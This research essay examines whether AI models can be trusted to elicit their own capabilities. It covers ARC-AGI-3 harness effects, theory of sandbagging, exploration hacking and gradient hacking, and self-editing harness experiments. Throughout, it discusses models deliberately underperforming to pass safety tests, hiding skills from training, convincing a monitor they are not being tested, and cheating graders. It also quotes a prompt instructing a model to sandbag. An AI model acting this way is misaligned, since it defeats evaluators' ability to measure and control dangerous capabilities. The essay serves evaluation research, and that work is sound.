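# Self-elicitation: letting an AI model bring out its own capabilities, and whether the result can be trusted

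## Background: how a model's capabilities are brought out, and by whom

Elicitation means getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. The person or model that does this is the elicitor. Training a language model produces a large set of numbers, the weights, which do nothing until someone writes an input and runs software that feeds it to the model and acts on the output. A test score therefore measures the weights together with the input and software the elicitor supplied. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) states that "evals rarely measure models in isolation".

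Much of the interest in elicitation comes from safety testing. Before a model is released, the developer's staff and sometimes outside evaluators test whether it can do dangerous things, such as break into computer systems. They need to know the most it can do, because a dangerous model may look harmless if they elicit its capabilities badly.

### What an elicitor can change

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a convenient example. It consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many levels the player clears and how many actions that takes compared with a human baseline. An elicitor can try to raise a model's score by changing its prompt, harness or training data.

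A single sentence in the prompt, the instructions a model receives, may matter a good deal. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games with and without one sentence inviting the model to include in each reply any context to carry forward. In a setup that automatically summarized old turns, the mean score was 63 out of 100 with the sentence and 36 without it. Lencevicius admits that the evidence is thin. Each mean rests on one counted run per game, the summary length limit also differed between the two conditions in three of the games, and two runs of the same configuration on one game differed by 40 points.

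The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the code around a model that supplies its prompts and tools and manages its steps and its context (the text available to the model when it produces its next output). A harness can greatly improve a model's score on one task without helping on another. The benchmark's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports an extreme case. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built by hand. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

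Changing the training data usually means fine-tuning, which is training the finished model a little further on chosen examples. *ARC-AGI-3* says that training on large numbers of synthetic lookalike games can raise a score, and the foundation tries to discount such gains on its official leaderboard. The source of the examples matters. A demonstration is a worked example of good performance from a source other than the evaluated model, such as a person's record of a solved game. Self-generated data, also called on-policy data, is sampled from the model being trained.

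An elicitor can also give the model the answers, knowingly or not. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Evaluators therefore withhold some tasks from the elicitor and use these held-out tasks only for the final score. ARC-AGI-3 has 55 semi-private games for this purpose.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, played the semi-private games under two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. These scores come from different reasoning settings (how much the model thinks before it acts), but a large gap remains when both harnesses use the same setting. The scores are 62.7% and 98.6% at the maximum setting, and 17.5% and 98.0% at the low setting.

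The two harnesses differ in what information the model still has after many turns. The Standard harness sends back a plain record of the game and the model's visible replies. It discards the model's private reasoning and drops the oldest turns when the record grows too long. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning between turns, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and condenses long histories.

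People, rather than Astra, designed the elicitation behind the 99.9% score. ARC Prize explains that the adapter lets a model use the context-management features built by its provider, in this case OpenAI. If anything, the Standard harness leaves more to the model, since Astra had to decide which notes to carry forward, and it developed a compact algebraic shorthand for them. Astra scored lower with this harness, but the difference should not be attributed to the notes, because the harness also discarded Astra's reasoning.

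OpenAI had the same experience with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 7.8% on the benchmark, which puzzled its developers, who had seen it solve open problems in mathematics. When they examined its attempts, they saw that it thought at length about every move but made little progress. They then noticed that the harness was discarding its reasoning after each action, although OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old turns raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

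François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted general settings open to every customer as fair testing but ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Later models seem to show the same split. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8% on the Standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter. Faisal's article is a second-hand news report, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

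### The weak-elicitor ceiling

The people who raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score above 7.8% knew how OpenAI trains and deploys its models. An elicitor without that knowledge could easily have mistaken 7.8% for the model's limit. The weak-elicitor ceiling is the limit on a measured score set by the elicitor's lack of skill, not by the model.

An elicitor tries a change, looks at what the model then produces, and keeps or drops the change. Someone who cannot do the task is worse at both choosing changes and judging the results. They tend to propose strategies they would use themselves, and they may not recognize a better one when the model finds it. They may even train it away if they reward answers that look right to them. This is less of a problem when success is easy to check, as when a program has to open a locked file. Evaluating a research plan or an attempt to deceive a monitor depends much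 more on the elicitor's own judgement.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives reasons to think a model's best strategy can look odd to a person. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did. A person writing instructions from their own working habits would probably not have suggested that. Steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking text, is a harder case because some methods may suit a model far better than others, and humans may not be able to guess which.

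How soon the ceiling will become a problem is debatable. Humans can make up for a lack of skill with time, and Redwood Research points out that a person can spend a week judging or constructing an action that an agent produces in five minutes. By that reasoning, the ceiling might not become a general problem until models far exceed human ability. But a model can be worse than people at most tasks and still be better at a dangerous one, and for that task the problem would arise much earlier.

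### Handing the work to the model

In self-elicitation, the model being evaluated writes its own prompts, harness or training data. This is appealing because of the weak-elicitor ceiling. Human elicitors do not improve at the same pace as models, so the gap between them may widen. A model that does its own eliciting could get better at it as its abilities grow, and it might find strategies that suit its strengths. Neither benefit is guaranteed, since a model could be good at a task but poor at writing a harness for it.

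In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had one model do all three jobs, which they call self-improvement. They are concerned with an attacker who has a model and some computing power but no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a freely available coding model, on tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students, in which the player must find a hidden string of text, the "flag".

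- To revise the prompt, the model read the record of its last failed attempt and wrote down what to stop doing and what to try next. The researchers added this advice to the task description for the following attempt.
- To revise the harness, it rewrote the part of the agent's code that controls each step, guided by how earlier versions had scored on 54 practice tasks.
- For training data, the researchers collected 33 of its own successful attempts on the practice tasks and fine-tuned it on them.

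The model's new harness and the fine-tuning on its own successes each raised performance on 36 held-out tasks. The revised prompts also helped, but in that case the model was retrying the test tasks themselves, and a program checked every flag. Wei and colleagues report a gain of more than 40% over the baseline for under $36 of computing. That figure overstates the method's benefit, because it compares several attempts with a baseline of one, which succeeded 58% of the time. In a fairer comparison, with the same number of attempts, revising the prompt each time solved more tasks than simply trying again.

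Newer models do some of this without a special procedure. When ARC Prize gave Astra a workspace where it could run code, Astra built tools for each game as it played. For one maze game, it wrote a route planner, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened on screen.

### When a model has a reason to look weak

The discussion so far assumes that the model is trying to perform well. A model may instead sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming for a strategic reason, such as appearing safe enough for release. A sandbagging model that elicits its own capabilities controls both its performance and the search for better performance.

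The trouble is that sandbagging can look just like other kinds of failure. The appendix to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) contains two prompts that make this easy to see. One simply asks the model to answer multiple-choice questions. The other adds that the model is under evaluation for dangerous knowledge, that too much competence will get it shut down, and that it should get as many answers wrong as possible. Under both prompts the whole reply must consist of a single letter in brackets. A wrong letter that the model chose on purpose is identical to a wrong letter that it chose in honest error. A refusal would at least be visible, since the model would decline to answer. And the format itself might amount to poor elicitation, because a model that has to answer in three characters has no room to write out its reasoning on a hard question. (The researchers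 supplied the motive here, so the prompt illustrates sandbagging and is no evidence that models do it unasked.)

Redwood Research also lists two cases that fall in between. In harm aversion, a model does a dangerous task badly because of a trained reluctance. In human imitation, it does only what a person would have done in its place. The model isn't acting strategically in either case. Whether poor performance is sandbagging depends on the reason for it, which a score does not show.

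Researchers studying elicitation need a model whose true ability they know. They build a model organism, which is a model they deliberately train to show an unwanted behaviour. *The Elicitation Game*, for example, used models with capabilities that stayed hidden until someone entered a password.

### What an inability argument needs

An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it cannot do a dangerous task, so it needs an upper limit on what the model can do. Measuring the model's performance on some attempts, however carefully, does not establish that limit. Breaking into a server once shows that a model can do it, but a failure covers only the attempts testers made, with the prompts and harness they used, and other attempts might succeed.

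With Astra, anyone who had argued from the Standard harness alone that the model could not score much above 63% would have been off by 37 points. *The Elicitation Game* also notes that people have sometimes brought out hidden capabilities long after a model's release.

Redwood Research separates two dangers that the limit has to cover. The first is that a person misuses the model. Testers play the attacker in this case, and the limit is credible if they are more skilled and better staffed than the real attackers would be. If the worry is terrorists acting alone, a hundred full-time testers may well be enough. The second danger is the model itself, which might perform worse in the test than it will after release. More skilled testers help less here, because the limit has to hold even if the model was holding back.

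Self-elicitation looks promising against the first danger, since it may give testers a more capable elicitor than they could otherwise find. It is less reassuring against the second, because the model searching for hidden ability might be the one hiding it. A high score is fairly easy to interpret in either case. If the model solved held-out tasks and the checker was sound, then the model can solve them, whoever wrote the harness. A low score is harder to interpret when the model elicits itself, because the model might be unable to do the task, might have elicited itself badly, or might have preferred not to reveal that it could do it.

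## Theory: what a self-elicited score can and cannot prove

### Capability as a best score

Suppose testers choose a task and decide which prompts, harnesses and training sets an elicitor may use, and how much time and computing power it may spend. The model's capability on that task, C, is the best score it could get with any permitted combination. Nobody can try every combination, so the elicitor searches for a while and picks one. The testers then measure the model's score with that combination on held-out tasks.

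An upper bound is much harder to get. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot supply one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether an elicitor has found the best combination. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (bugs that let a program write past the end of a block of memory) in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of security flaws. With a new harness from a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), any provider's own test has this weakness, since an outsider with a better harness or more computing power may exceed the provider's score.

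Fine-tuning complicates the definition. With enough examples, an elicitor could teach the model something it could not do before, and the score would then reflect the training data as much as the model. Testers have to limit the training they allow, and any limit is somewhat arbitrary. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) calls an ability latent if a similar prompt or a small change to the weights would bring it out, but offers this only as a heuristic.

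### Lack of skill and lack of willingness

A score can fall short of C because the elicitor is not good enough or because the model holds back. To separate these causes, let s be the measured score, and let t be the score that the same elicitor would have got if the model had tried its best throughout. Then:

C − s = (C − t) + (t − s)

The gap C − t comes from the elicitor's lack of skill, and the gap t − s comes from the model's unwillingness. If C is 90, t is 70 and s is 40, the testers see only the score of 40, which is 20 points lower because of lack of skill and 30 points lower because of unwillingness.

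Self-elicitation may shrink the skill gap, but the model still controls the willingness gap. A model that is holding back can write a mediocre harness and then also use it poorly.

A sandbagging model can give wrong answers even when an outsider writes the prompts. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a formal version of this point, describing each model by the inputs it can tell apart. A model that can tell apart everything a weaker model can is able, in principle, to ignore the extra distinctions and reproduce the weaker model's behaviour exactly. An evaluator who looks only at behaviour could not then distinguish the two, however hard the questions or elaborate the harness.

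A model that can tell two inputs apart may still treat them alike, but a model that cannot has no choice, so it will fail a test that requires different replies. Mahran finds the same asymmetry in what models report about themselves. A test can refute a model's false claim that it can distinguish two inputs, but no behavioural test can refute a false claim that it cannot.

The proof shows only that a perfect imitation exists. The model might not be able to compute it, and a poor imitation could be detected. Mahran also treats a fine-tuned model as a new model, so the result does not rule out that training would reveal the ability.

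Outside elicitation is safer than self-elicitation only if the outsider's method works on an uncooperative model. A well-written prompt might fail. Training on demonstrations has a better chance because it changes the model instead of relying on it to cooperate.

### A worked example

The following numbers illustrate how much skill might be worth giving up for a method that works on an unwilling model. Nobody has measured them for a real model.

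Before any testing, there is a 50% chance that the model can do some dangerous task. An incapable model never passes the test. A capable model has a 1/3 chance of withholding the capability. If it doesn't withhold, self-elicitation reveals the capability 90% of the time. An outsider with a method that overcomes withholding reveals it 60% of the time either way.

In a hypothetical group of 300 such models, 150 are capable. Of these, 50 withhold the capability and 100 are willing to show it. Self-elicitation reveals the capability in 90 of the willing models, so the other 60 capable models get a low score, along with all 150 incapable ones. A low-scoring model therefore has a 60 in 210 chance of being capable, or about 29%. The chance is the same for the outsider, who also finds 90 of the 150 capable models.

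Testers could use both methods. Self-elicitation misses all 50 withholding models and 10 willing ones. The outsider also misses 20 of the 50 and, if the two methods' misses are independent when the model is willing, 4 of the 10. That leaves 24 capable models among the 174 with two low scores, or about 14%.

Now suppose that the outsider only writes prompts, and that the prompts work 60% of the time on a willing model and never on an unwilling one. The outsider finds 60 capable models and misses 90, so a model that scores low still has a 38% chance of being capable. The table shows what happens as the probability of withholding changes.

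| Probability that a capable model withholds | Chance it is capable after low score: self-elicitation | Outsider who overcomes unwillingness | Outsider who only prompts | Low scores from self-elicitation and the outsider who overcomes unwillingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 29% | 29% | 4% |
| 1/10 | 16% | 29% | 32% | 7% |
| 1/3 | 29% | 29% | 38% | 14% |
| 2/3 | 41% | 29% | 44% | 22% |
| 1 | 50% | 29% | 50% | 29% |

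The probability of withholding must be below 1/3 for self-elicitation to be better than the outsider who overcomes unwillingness. It only has to be below 1 for self-elicitation to be better than the outsider who only prompts, because both methods need a willing model and self-elicitation gets more out of a willing model. This assumes that asking the model to elicit itself doesn't make it more likely to withhold, which it could if the model can tell from the request that it is being tested.

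*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the general rule behind these calculations. If a procedure succeeds with probability q₁ on a dangerous model and q₀ on a safe one, then n independent failures multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. In the example, q₀ is zero and q₁ is 0.6 for each method when the model withholds with probability 1/3, so each low score multiplies the odds by 0.4. If a self-written harness sometimes fooled the checker, these false positives would raise q₀, and a low score would be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

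The rule is easy to misuse because it requires independent failures. When each attempt builds on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if the model revises its harness a thousand times. Kaur also notes that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, that strategy limits how much any combination of tests can reveal. In the example, adding the prompting outsider to self-elicitation lowers the chance only from 29% to 26%. More tests that need the model's cooperation could not lower it below 25%, because the 50 withholding models would score low on all of them.

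Kaur recommends estimating q₁ by trying the procedure on a reference model that testers know to be capable. Testers could estimate the 90% and the 60% in the example this way, but not the 1/3, because one model's cooperation is weak evidence about another's.

Evidence about withholding has to come from somewhere else. Clymer, in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, suggests checking whether the model can think of a sandbagging strategy, whether its scores depart from the trend of earlier models, and whether it does unusually badly on easy problems. These checks are more likely to expose a model that sandbags on only a few tasks, since ordinary training is more likely to remove sandbagging that extends across many. But testers need some expectation of how well the model should do, and they may have none for a task such as fooling a tool that reads its internal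 activity. When Clymer wrote this in January 2025, he thought models could barely reason about sandbagging, and testers would have to reassess this for each new model.

### What each kind of test assumes

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger (2023) asks what testers have to believe about a model before they can trust a test of it. He sorts tests by whether and how they train the model.

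Without training, testers have to assume that the model is not gaming the evaluation, because nothing penalizes a wrong answer and a model that knows it is being tested can give whatever answer suits it. Hubinger doubts that testers could keep the test secret from an advanced model. A cautious model could assume it was being tested until it saw something testers could not fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, an example he credits to Paul Christiano. The factors would be easy to check, but the number is so large that nobody knows how to factorize it, so a tester would find it practically impossible to produce them.

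Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts and strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. This makes sandbagging harder, but testers have to assume that the model isn't exploration hacking, which means avoiding successful actions so that training cannot reinforce them.

Testers can also fine-tune on ready-made examples drawn from the same pool as the test questions. The model does not choose these examples, so it cannot hide successes by refusing to explore. The remaining risk is gradient hacking, in which a model influences how training changes it, for instance by committing in advance to fail badly if its goal changes. Hubinger thinks this would be very difficult, and he would probably trust such tests until models were well beyond human ability. He gives the key assumption for tests based on understanding how a model works inside as "???", since nobody knew how to measure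 that understanding reliably.

This scheme is discouraging for self-elicitation. A model that writes its own prompts or harness goes through no training, so its score can be trusted only if it isn't gaming the evaluation. Fine-tuning a model on its own best attempts is a simple form of reinforcement learning, so exploration hacking is a danger. Only fine-tuning on examples from another source falls into Hubinger's most trusted category of behavioural test. He is confident that gradient hacking is generally hard, but says it might be easy for a model that can edit its own weights or record its commitments in a database. A self-written harness with permanent notes could provide such a database.

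Clymer worries less about gradient hacking than about what he calls more boring failures. People may be able to collect only a handful of demonstrations, which might be too few for training to work. He also shows how a random split between training and test tasks can go wrong. Suppose testers collect ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the rest. If the model sandbags only on collusion, meaning secret cooperation with other AI systems, and collusion is one of the test tasks, training does not address the sandbagging.

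Another problem is that models may recognize text they did not write. A model could learn to copy human demonstrations faithfully and still sandbag whenever it writes the whole answer itself. Clymer relays Fabien Roger's proposed remedy of inserting human passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so that the model cannot predict who will write the next word.

Hubinger's assumptions about behavioural tests all concern whether the model is willing to show what it can do. Even if they all held, the elicitor might still have missed the best prompt or trained on poor examples. His ranking is a good guide to which methods an unwilling model could defeat, but the method that is hardest to defeat will not necessarily get the highest score from a willing model.

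### What demonstrations can guarantee

Shlegeris and Stastny (2025), in Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, claim that training a model on demonstrations elicits performance up to the quality of the demonstrations or the model's ability to imitate them, whichever is lower. They assume that testers have enough demonstrations and that these resemble the tasks in the test.

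Their example is a model that may be hiding its strength at chess. Testers fine-tune it on grandmasters' moves. If it then plays as well as a grandmaster, it might have been even stronger before the training, because the demonstrations gave it no reason to play better. If it plays worse than a grandmaster, its true strength was probably below that level.

That second inference is valuable because it lets us conclude inability from failure, as an inability argument must. It works well for chess, where the quality of a move doesn't depend on who makes it. It is less secure for tasks that people and models approach differently. Shlegeris and Stastny describe a model that fails after training on records of human hackers, although it could have succeeded by breaking the job into different steps or reasoning through it in its own way. Its failure to imitate them would be weak evidence that it can't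 hack. A sandbagging model could hold back specifically on methods that are useful only to AI systems.

Demonstrations are also expensive for the models that matter most, because reasoning models write very long passages of text before answering, and paying people to write enough of these by hand would be impractical. But Jang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on example solutions quickly restored abilities they had trained models to hold back, so the method has some experimental support where good examples exist.

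Without demonstrations, testers can train the model on its own attempts, but then it may hide what it knows. Shlegeris and Stastny imagine a model that discovered an unknown flaw in the Linux operating system while learning from its source code. Testers reward it for breaking into a Linux machine. If it reliably avoids mentioning the flaw, training has no success to reinforce. This behavior, called exploration hacking, is easiest when the model already knows what to avoid and is unlikely to stumble on it.

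A model might also fail to develop an ability that it could have learned. Shlegeris and Stastny call this "not living up to their potential" and distinguish it from hiding an ability the model already has. A model that does not know which of ten approaches works best could pick one arbitrarily and stick to it, so neither the model nor the training process would find out whether another was better. This is harder to sustain than hiding a known flaw, because the model does not know which actions will earn a reward and may take one by accident.

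The difference matters when a model writes its own training data. It could leave out examples that reveal a skill it has, or write examples that teach it nothing. Both lower its score and count as a shortfall from C if better training data was permitted. Hiding a skill is more dangerous, because the model could use it against people as soon as it had the chance. It could not use a skill it had never learned, though someone who stole the weights could still train that skill into it.

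Shlegeris and Stastny note that testers trying to overcome sandbagging might accidentally teach the model something it did not know. A high score would then be a fair measure of the trained model but would overstate what the original could do.

### Tasks that people can check but not do

Many dangerous tasks are easier to check than to demonstrate. Carlsmith (2023), in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, proposes that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model to do such a task if it is able to. The hypothesis does not cover wildly superhuman models. Carlsmith uses "sandbagging" broadly, to include cases where a model does not know it has the ability.

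Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Carl Shulman. A computer will show a blue banana only if someone has hacked it. The testers do not know how to hack it, but they can see whether the banana is there. The hypothesis implies that if the model can hack the computer, the testers could probably train it to produce the banana, even if it is strongly averse to hacking. Carlsmith also gives a weaker version of the hypothesis, limited to tasks that people can already do, where they could show the model what it should have done.

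The main argument in favour is that the knowledge is already in the model, and the check gives training something to reward. Shulman considers a comparison between a model and a spy in the Manhattan Project, who could do good scientific work while keeping his secret loyalties. He replies that nobody was altering the spy's brain to reinforce whatever he was doing when he accidentally helped the project more. Training does something like that to a model, so a hidden motive might be harder to preserve.

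The argument against is that training needs a success to reward. If the model shows only failed attempts, and the testers do not know what a successful one would look like, they have nothing to reinforce. One reply to Carlsmith's post compared the model's never succeeding to avoiding nicotine addiction by never trying nicotine. Another gave the example of a secret slogan that AI systems would use to start a rebellion. Testers could check any slogan the model suggested by giving it to another copy and watching what it did, but the model could keep the real one secret just by never writing it.

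A third reply was that the hypothesis is true by definition if a model counts as capable only when someone can quickly fine-tune it to do the task. One suggested fix was to call a model capable if training on some set of at most 1,000 examples would enable it to do the task, even if nobody knew how to write them. The hypothesis could then be refuted, but testers could not apply the definition directly to a task they cannot do.

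Carlsmith is unsure whether the hypothesis is true. He thinks much depends on how confident the model is that people cannot do the task. If people can do it, they may train the model on demonstrations and change the motives it was trying to protect. A cautious model would sandbag only on tasks where such training seemed unlikely, and those tasks might be hard for it to identify, especially if people had help from other AI systems.

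As Carlsmith says, this would make sandbagging a bad gamble but not impossible. That is weak support for an inability argument, because testers would have to predict how the model weighs the risks, and in cases like the Linux flaw or the secret slogan it might be right to conclude that it could sandbag safely. The hypothesis is more encouraging for people who want useful work from a model they do not trust, since they can check each piece of work and need not show that the model could do no better.

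### The central dilemma

Demonstrations can make an unwilling model perform, but they miss strategies that only the model would find. To elicit those strategies, testers need the model's cooperation, which is in doubt.

Clymer's example is a model that recognizes the owner of an anonymous Twitter account from the style and content of the posts, and uses this to convince the AI system monitoring it that they are not in a test. A tester writing demonstrations in a hurry would be unlikely to think of this, and even then might not be able to identify the owner. Barnett and Thiergart make the same objection to relying on fine-tuning to bring out superhuman abilities and new kinds of attack, because testers cannot train a model on examples they do not have.

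There are partial ways around this. Hubinger suggests training on weak human examples first, then using reinforcement learning to look for stronger ones. If the model cannot distinguish the tasks people could demonstrate from the rest, it cannot pick out the tasks on which it can safely hold back. Clymer suggests that people steer the search by proposing a strategy and checking that the model carries it out properly, but this works only for strategies that someone thinks to propose. Shlegeris and Stastny consider letting several untrusted models explore at once and, if one tries something that succeeds, training the others on it. They expect this to help much less when every model can identify what to avoid.

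All of these become more useful if training on demonstrable tasks makes the model stop sandbagging in general. Shlegeris and Stastny think this is possible, but they worry that the model would learn to stop sandbagging only on the sort of task that appears in the training set. If the training did generalize, testers could train on demonstrations first and then ask the same model to elicit itself. In the worked example, if the probability of withholding fell from 1/3 to 1/10, the chance that a model with a poor self-elicited score is capable would fall from 29% to 16%. But testers would find it hard to confirm the improvement on tasks that nobody can demonstrate, which are the tasks they need self-elicitation for.

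### Whose performance the test has to limit

Most safety arguments require a limit only on what a particular person or model could do with the model being tested, not on C, the best score anyone could get from it. Clymer's definition of a capability evaluation reflects this. The evaluation should produce an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in a given deployment. Testers replace the actor they fear with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. The stand-in's score is a lower bound on C, but it can also be an upper bound on what the feared actor could achieve.

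Clymer uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for cases where the feared actor is a person. Testers should include self-elicitation among their methods in these cases, because attackers can also ask the model to write its own harness. Carlsmith thinks sandbagging matters less here. If the model isn't deliberately interfering with the test, and the testers are about as good as the attackers at eliciting the dangerous behaviour, their result should be accurate. If the model held back for testers but cooperated with attackers, the result would understate what attackers could elicit.

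The comparison can also go out of date. If a developer publishes the weights, people may keep improving harnesses and training methods for years, and no team of testers can represent everyone who will work on them. Clymer proposes repeating the evaluation as methods improve, but this helps only if the developer still controls the model and can respond to a worse result.

He uses the term generalization-bounding elicitation for tests against the other danger, a model that performs better after release than it did in the test. A good argument for letting the model do the eliciting in these tests is that, after release, a model acting against its developer's wishes would have to elicit its own abilities without an expert to write it a better prompt. It would choose its own strategy, build its own tools and decide what to write in its notes.

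Testers therefore need to know how well the model would do by its own efforts if it were trying, not C. When the model is the elicitor, this is t. A model that is bad at writing harnesses would also be bad at it in deployment, so testers do not have to correct for that weakness. An outside elicitor might set the limit too low. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned system might be far better at using its abilities than testers are at eliciting them. One reply to Carlsmith's post suggests judging testers' elicitation by this standard, asking whether a fully autonomous system with similar resources could do better.

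For this to work, testers would have to give the model resources similar to those it might have after release, or leave a generous margin for the difference. A model that has two days and one computer in the test might have months and many copies of itself after release. It might also get help from people or other AI systems, or find a way to train itself further.

They would also need evidence that the model had tried, and a dangerous model has the most reason not to. They could partly check this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on demonstrations after the model has elicited itself. If the copy does much better, the model may have been holding back, but it may also have been bad at elicitation, or the copy may have learned something new from the demonstrations. If the copy does no better and the demonstrations were good, the model was probably not hiding anything they could have brought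 out, though it could still be hiding a method of its own.

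## Experiments with cooperative models that write their own prompts and harnesses

When a model has no reason to hold back, any shortfall in its score comes from the elicitor's lack of skill, so experiments with cooperative models measure fairly cleanly how well models elicit their own capabilities. They could also show whether a model does this better than a weaker elicitor would, which is the main argument for self-elicitation.

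### The self-editing loop

Most of these experiments use some version of the same loop:

1. The model attempts a batch of practice tasks with its current harness, while software records what it writes, which commands it runs and what comes back.
2. A program or another model grades the attempts.
3. The same model, in a new session, reads the records and grades, works out what went wrong and edits the harness.
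4. The researchers' software checks the new version and either accepts it or keeps the old one.
5. After a few rounds, the researchers freeze the harness and score the model on held-out tasks.

The weights never change. The model doesn't have to predict where it will fail, because it can see in the records that a command never finished or that it forgot to submit an answer. It still has to work out why it failed and whether a different harness would have helped.

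Earlier systems used similar loops. TextGrad (2024) and GEPA (2025) improved prompts automatically, using a model's written comments on earlier attempts. Gödel Agent (2024) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) let coding agents rewrite their own programs. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) dates the move to improving whole harnesses to 2026.

Current versions differ mainly in how much the model may change and what a new harness must do to be accepted. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model makes small edits in response to particular failures, and an edit is kept only if regression tests show that it hasn't broken something that used to work. Xu let the model change almost anything and accepted any version that ran.

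### Starting from 49 lines

Xu gave the model as much of the work as possible. One frozen model both solved the tasks and edited the harness. It ran on that same harness while editing, so a bad edit could also spoil its next editing session. The initial harness was 49 lines of Python containing a short prompt, one tool for running shell commands, and a loop that stopped when the model replied without using the tool. It did not limit how long a command could run or how much text a command could return.

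In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover engineering work in a terminal, requests in simulated phone apps, questions about old US Treasury documents, customer service for a bank, and repairs to large software projects. The model then received its source code, its notes from earlier rounds and the complete records, with no summary and no advice on where to look. But Xu limited how many lines it could add, from 500 in the first round to 100 in the fifth, because in early trials the harness had filled up with rules that suited only individual tasks.

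The table shows average scores on the held-out tasks. The engineers' harness is OpenAI's Codex for the two GPT models and Anthropic's Claude Code for the two GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Model | 49-line harness | Engineers' harness | Self-edited harness | Gain over 49 lines (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 59.0 | +5.26 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 59.6 | 60.6 | +4.95 (1.5 to 8.6) |
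| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 54.3 | 55.1 | +1.93 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 54.8 | 37.2 | −9.23 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each improved by about five points and ended roughly level with the engineers' harnesses. Sol's result is more impressive because OpenAI built Codex for its own models, whereas Anthropic did not build Claude Code for GLM. Sol's result also seems repeatable. Xu ran its five rounds three times from the beginning, and the final averages were 60.7, 61.0 and 60.2. A run usually took 9 to 14 hours and, for Sol, cost about $200 to $650.

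The smaller model in each family did worse. The interval for GLM-5.3-Flash includes zero, so it may not have improved at all, and GPT-5.6 Luna finished well below where it started.

Xu also tested Sol's harness on five benchmarks that were not used in the editing. The average rose by 12.5 points, from 58.5 to 70.9, compared with 71.2 with Codex. This was more than twice the gain on the familiar benchmarks, but nearly all of it came from BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark with a very large collection of web pages. With the 49-line harness, 65 of the 100 tasks crashed because a broad search could return tens of millions of characters, more than the model could accept. The self-edited harness cut long outputs short, and Sol answered 57 of those 65 correctly. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. The new harness did no visible harm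 on unfamiliar work, but it helped only where the edits happened to fix a problem in the old one.

A model that edits its own harness might also find ways to cheat, as METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, has reported in other tests. Xu took several precautions:

- Every task description forbade the model to take answers from published solutions or evaluation files.
- The software added the reference answers and grading tests only after the model had finished.
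- During editing sessions, the model could reach only a few websites, such as those that distribute software packages.
- A script searched every evaluation record for suspicious behaviour, and other AI agents examined whatever it flagged.

No cheating was confirmed. A script can miss a trick that nobody anticipated, but the same checks applied to all three harnesses, so undetected cheating would explain the gains only if it was more common with the self-edited harness.

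### What the edits repair

Xu's harnesses show little sign of strategies that suit the model and that people would not think of, which is one hope for self-elicitation. All four models soon added a cap on the length of command output, time limits for commands, and a way to shorten a long conversation. Three of them added a check that the model had delivered its work before stopping. An engineer would probably have added the same things. Xu also suggested more ambitious components in the instructions, such as long-term memory and subagents (helper copies that take on part of a task), but no model built either.

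Sol went a little further by changing the harness to clear the conversation and have a fresh session review the result, using only the original task and the files. Sol's reason, given in its third-round notes, was that a model checking its work in the same conversation tends to repeat the reasoning that led to the answer.

Almost all of Sol's gain came from attempts that had previously crashed or run out of time. Crashes fell from 7% of its runs to about 2%, while wrong answers became slightly more common, since a run that no longer crashes can still end in a mistake. By contrast, more than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from tasks it had finished but got wrong with the 49-line harness, so its edits seem to have improved how it solved problems. The evidence is thin, because the interval for that part of the gain runs from 0.1 to 6.6 points.

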